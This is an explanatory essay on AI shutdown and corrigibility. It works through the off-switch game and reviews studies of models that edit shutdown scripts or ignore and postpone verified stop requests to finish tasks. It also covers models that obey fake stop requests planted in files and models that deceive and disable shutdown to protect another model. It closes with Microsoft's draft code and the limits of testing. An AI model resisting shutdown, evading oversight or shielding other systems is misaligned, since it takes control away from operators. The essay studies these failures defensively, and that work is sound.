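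Suppose the plant agent wants to increase the flow of reactant. It believes the change is worth +10 to the plant's owner with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The expected value of acting at once is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

An owner who never errs would allow the change if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Deferring to her is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The agent gains 2 by leaving its off switch alone, because the owner's decision gives it new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human.

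But people make mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly 30% of the time, whether the change is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.9 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.3 × (−20) = 5.7.

Acting at once is still worth 7, so the agent now does better by disabling the switch, although it is trying to help the owner as much as before. The incentive to defer disappears once she errs more than 2 times in 11, or about 18% of the time. That limit depends on how confident the agent is:

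| Agent's probability that the change is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect owner | Error rate above which deferring no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

An agent that is 99% sure its action is right has a reason to defer only to an owner who is almost never wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car's job is clear and the toddler can't judge its driving. By the same reasoning, a very capable AI could conclude that it shouldn't leave the switch to a plant operator.

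The 30% figure treats all mistakes alike, but people may be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this with a formula in which the human permits an action worth *U* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. If the owner wrongly stops the good change 30% of the time, the formula implies that she lets the bad one through only about 16% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 6.0, which is still less than 7.

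### What the game assumes

The game assumes the agent wants what the owner wants. An agent that values only tonnes of product gains nothing from learning her opinion, however unsure it is about her preferences. Developers would first have to train the right goal into the agent, and the game includes no method for doing so. This is the most damaging objection, because people need the off switch most when that training has gone wrong.

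The agent's uncertainty must also be accurate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that its initial beliefs match the true odds. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game with an opening move in which nature draws the action's value at random, and the agent must choose without seeing the result. If the agent gives no weight to a harmful outcome that is possible, it has no incentive to defer. The incentive also shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain, which can be harmful if the agent is wrong.

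A third assumption is that the human knows what the action is worth. The plant's owner may know only what the agent's screens show her. If those readings are incomplete, she will make more mistakes, and the agent will have more reason to bypass her. Giving her a separate thermometer therefore improves her decisions and gives an agent that wants to help her more reason to respect them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the game leaves out repeated decisions, several humans, deception and any drawback to disabling the switch. They use the game to argue for building agents that are uncertain about their goals, and a simple model is enough for that purpose. The game doesn't predict how often a language model will interfere with a shutdown.

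### Unfinished tasks

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a Palisade Research study by Schlatter and colleagues, put models in a situation much like the coffee robot's. In the version that other researchers repeated, a model partway through a set of maths problems learns that asking for the next one will shut down its computer. The model can edit the shutdown program, as the model in Palisade's robot-dog test could, and the remedy is again to remove its permission to edit it.

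Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials (95% confidence interval 96–98%) even when researchers explicitly told them not to. That is the highest rate across all the models and wordings, so it is the worst case observed rather than typical behavior.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment, with 1,000 runs for each wording. It counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem and so triggered the shutdown. A run in which the model first tried to save its work therefore counted as a failure, even if the model never touched the shutdown program.

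Gemini complied in 7% of runs when it had no advance instruction about shutdown. Compliance rose to 84% when the team warned it in the instructions that a shutdown might come and told it to comply, and to 100% when they added that complying took priority over everything else, including the maths. It stayed at 100% when the team told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown under the same two wordings, in 500 runs each.

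The team also removed the conflict by asking for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted then too, so the team concluded that the models had mostly been unsure which instruction took priority.

BlueDot published a small, week-long independent check of Palisade's shutdown tests. It ran Palisade's code with an instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, and o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs. Palisade had reported 23.4% for the same model and instruction. With wording modelled on DeepMind's, o4-mini did not resist in any of another 100 runs.

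The table shows the results for Gemini and o4-mini. Any delay counts as resistance in the DeepMind figures, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Model | What the instructions told it about shutdown | Resistance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing in advance | 93% | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Comply | 16% | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Comply, ahead of every other instruction | 0% | Google DeepMind |
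| o4-mini | Allow it, even if the task is unfinished | 23.4%, then 15% | Palisade Research, then BlueDot |
| o4-mini | Comply, ahead of every other instruction | 0% | Google DeepMind and BlueDot |

### The dispute over the cause

Palisade had meanwhile run a follow-up with clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and also found that it worked less well than DeepMind's wording. Both groups therefore agree that clearer instructions help a great deal, but they disagree about what the remaining resistance means.

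Ambiguity doesn't easily explain why models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, since moving a sentence doesn't make it less clear. It also doesn't easily explain why Grok 4 usually resisted shutdown despite an instruction that GPT-5 always obeyed.

A commenter on DeepMind's post objected that the team had explained away the behaviour that matters. The commenter argued that the models do notice that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, that a firm enough instruction only outweighs this reasoning, and that developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that the reasoning was narrow, since the model had a particular task and shutdown would prevent it. The researcher thought a general tendency towards self-preservation was possible but saw no evidence for it in this experiment.

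The models may also have doubted that the shutdown was real. In 89% of the runs where Gemini was told to comply but didn't, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. Because the models may have taken the experiment for a puzzle, the results are weak evidence about whether they were trying to survive or were confused.

DeepMind's explanation better accounts for most of the resistance in this environment, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who has to rely on a stop command. DeepMind itself describes the problem as a risk of accidents and warns that its wording may not work elsewhere. A plant's instructions will often conflict. An agent might have orders to finish a batch and a general rule to allow shutdown. If it keeps the heating on after a stop command, the reactor overheats whatever the agent's reason was.

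Even with zero failures in 1,000 independent runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 30 failures in 10,000 shutdowns. For BlueDot's 100 runs, the corresponding limit is 3%.

### Stop requests that a model can verify

A model that ignores a stop request may have a good reason to doubt it. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent, for example in a web page or a file, can write "stop now". In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by letting the model check who sent the request.

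They take a recording of an agent at work, cut it at some point, insert a shutdown request and ask a model to continue from there. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. If it asks for the check, a separate program reports whether the trusted operator signed the request, and the model then decides what to do.

The recordings came from two sets of test problems, SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with AI. The researchers ran 63,000 tests, using 50 recordings from each source, ten positions in each recording, six kinds of request and seven models. They released the study in October 2026, and several of the models already have successors.

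The first three columns of figures show how often each model failed to stop when it could check the signature. The fourth gives results from Terminal-Bench without the check. The last shows how often a model wrongly stopped when the researchers planted an unsigned request in a file or query result it read.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no check | Wrongly stopped, of 32 |
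|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 |

The signature check seems to help a great deal. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of Terminal-Bench tests without it and in none with it. However, the tests without the check also left out the instructions naming a trusted operator and the reminder that a check was available, and these may account for some of the improvement.

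A model that can't verify a stop request may obey a fake one or ignore a real one. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored real requests, but it also obeyed 26 of the 32 fake ones, so an outsider could halt it by leaving text where the model would read it. Qwen ignored all the fake requests and nearly half the real ones. A plant's owner could avoid this trade-off by signing every stop request and keeping the signing key away from the agent.

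A model may confirm that a request to stop is genuine and still not obey it. Of the SWE-chat responses that failed to stop, 60.8% came after the model had learned that the signature was valid. In one test, Kimi K3 checked a request, found it genuine and postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

### Why models carried on

The reason models most often gave for not stopping varied with the task. On Terminal-Bench, they described the request as suspicious in 38.6% of the responses where they failed to stop, though few of those models had used the signature check. On SWE-chat, they put the task first in 25.8% of such responses. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in about half. In one kind of request, the agent was told that it had nearly used up its computing budget and should stop. Kimi took this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before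 running out of budget".

Another AI model sorted these explanations into categories, and Biyani and colleagues don't treat them as proof of what caused the behaviour. The explanations fit DeepMind's account better than they fit a drive to survive. But unclear instructions can't account for every failure, because these were plain requests to stop and an operator's signature was available to confirm them.

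The wording of the request mattered too. Qwen failed to stop in 18.2% of SWE-chat tests when the request simply told it to stop, compared with an average of 1.4% across all models and requests in those tests. The effect of timing varied by task. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6% early in a recording to 6.1% near the end, when it had less work left. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's fell from 21.6% to 2.9%.

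Most failures on the two sets of test problems were also easy to miss because the model usually issued its next command without refusing or asking for a delay. Monitoring software that looks only for refusals would overlook them. The operator has to check that the work has stopped, preferably with an instrument that the agent doesn't run.

A valve that failed 11.7% of the time, Qwen's rate, would be too unreliable for even the lowest safety integrity level (SIL), while one that failed 0.3% of the time, GPT-5.6-Sol's rate, would fall within SIL 2. But a model's behavior, unlike a valve's, can depend on how the technician phrases a request and how close a batch is to completion. These rates are averages over six requests and 50 recordings, so they can't serve as failure rates for a plant with different requests and work.

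Biyani and colleagues also had two other AI models score each transcript from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be an evaluation. After the shutdown request, the SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for real use, while the other two sets scored at least 0.95. This makes SWE-chat the best guide to everyday behaviour, although the scores don't show whether the tested models recognised the tests.

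The most important gap is that the models only had to respond to a stop request that had already arrived. An agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would have scored as fully obedient. The researchers also blocked the commands the models proposed, and tested goals that people had given the models rather than harmful goals picked up in training. The results are good evidence about how a software agent responds to a stop request, but almost no evidence about whether an agent would try to prevent one.

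### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

Developers also write down the dispositions they want their models to have and use the document in training. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code will guide the company's models from 2027.

The draft forbids a model from resisting correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. This is one of several limits that neither users nor the companies deploying the model can override (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The model also may not deceive people or collude with other systems to escape oversight, or extend its goals beyond what its operator asked for.

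BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) adds that the model must treat any violation of the code as a failure. This addresses the motive that came up often in the shutdown tests. Under the draft, an agent that ignores a stop request to finish a batch has failed, even if the batch is good.

In the off-switch game, the agent defers because it expects the human to improve the outcome, so it has no reason to defer to someone who errs too often. Microsoft's draft instead requires the model to accept shutdown even when the model thinks the person is mistaken. A model that had fully absorbed this rule would accept a needless shutdown in the example above and give up an expected value of 7. The owner of a plant with a safe state should gladly accept that loss, because she can restart the process the next day.

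The rule applies only to authorised people, so an AI must be able to identify them. Biyani and colleagues' results suggest that developers should supply a signature check with the rule. If the AI administers the accounts that define who is authorised, it could remove everyone's authority and still comply with the rule's wording, though the ban on evading oversight should cover that.

An agent can also hand work to other agents. According to Gibson, the draft requires those agents to operate under limits at least as strict as its own and to honour shutdown instructions. This would cover an agent that hands control of the valves to a second agent before it stops, but not one that leaves them to a simple script, which has no disposition to follow such instructions. The operator therefore still needs a list of every program the agent has started.

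Models may also interfere when people want to stop a different AI. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper by researchers at two University of California campuses, who gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to preserve the other model, and their methods included deception and disabling the shutdown. A company that puts one AI in charge of another's off switch should therefore test both.

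A written code describes how a company intends its model to behave, but tests are needed to show that the model follows it. Microsoft asked for public comments on its code for six weeks, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, told Reuters that the company would then use the code to train its models. Anthropic already trains its models on a similar document, *Claude's Constitution*, which warns that a model's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

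### How far to rely on a disposition

The best argument for working on dispositions is that an AI keeps them wherever it runs. A model that copies itself to another company's computers leaves behind the plant's relays, seals and key switches, but keeps its training, which is stored in its weights. A disposition may also prevent harm that no one wrote a rule against, including attempts to win over the people who hold the keys.

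But an AI can also lose its disposition when it escapes. Anyone who has the weights can retrain them. An agent that moves only its instructions and passwords may run on another model that behaves differently. Even the same weights don't guarantee the same behaviour, since Qwen failed to stop thirteen times as often on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench. So although a disposition is the only safeguard an escaping AI takes with it, the AI's behaviour in a new place remains uncertain.

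Verification is the harder problem. To show with 95% confidence that a model resists fewer than one shutdown in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use closely enough that the model behaved the same way in both. No number of trials would rule out a model that complies until it has an opportunity worth taking, unless the trials included that opportunity.

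Interpretability research may eventually let people check a model's goals more directly. In DeepMind's study, reading the model's written reasoning helped explain its behaviour, but changing the instructions and counting the results gave stronger evidence. For now, nobody can inspect a model as an engineer inspects a relay, so an owner shouldn't rely on a model's disposition alone to keep dangerous equipment safe.

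Training for corrigibility is still just as useful. Let *q* be the yearly chance that the agent at the plant pushes the reactor past its limits on purpose. A separate safety system cut the yearly risk of a deliberate accident from *q* to about 0.01*q*. Better training lowers *q*, so it helps with or without that system.

If an agent already administers everything, its owner can still use recordings of its past work to test how it responds to stop requests. She can insert signed requests into the recordings, in the words her staff use, including in the last minutes of a valuable batch, and count how often the agent carries on. She would need to repeat the test after every change of model, system prompt or tools. A failure would be a clear reason to take away the agent's access at once, but a perfect score would not justify giving it more.
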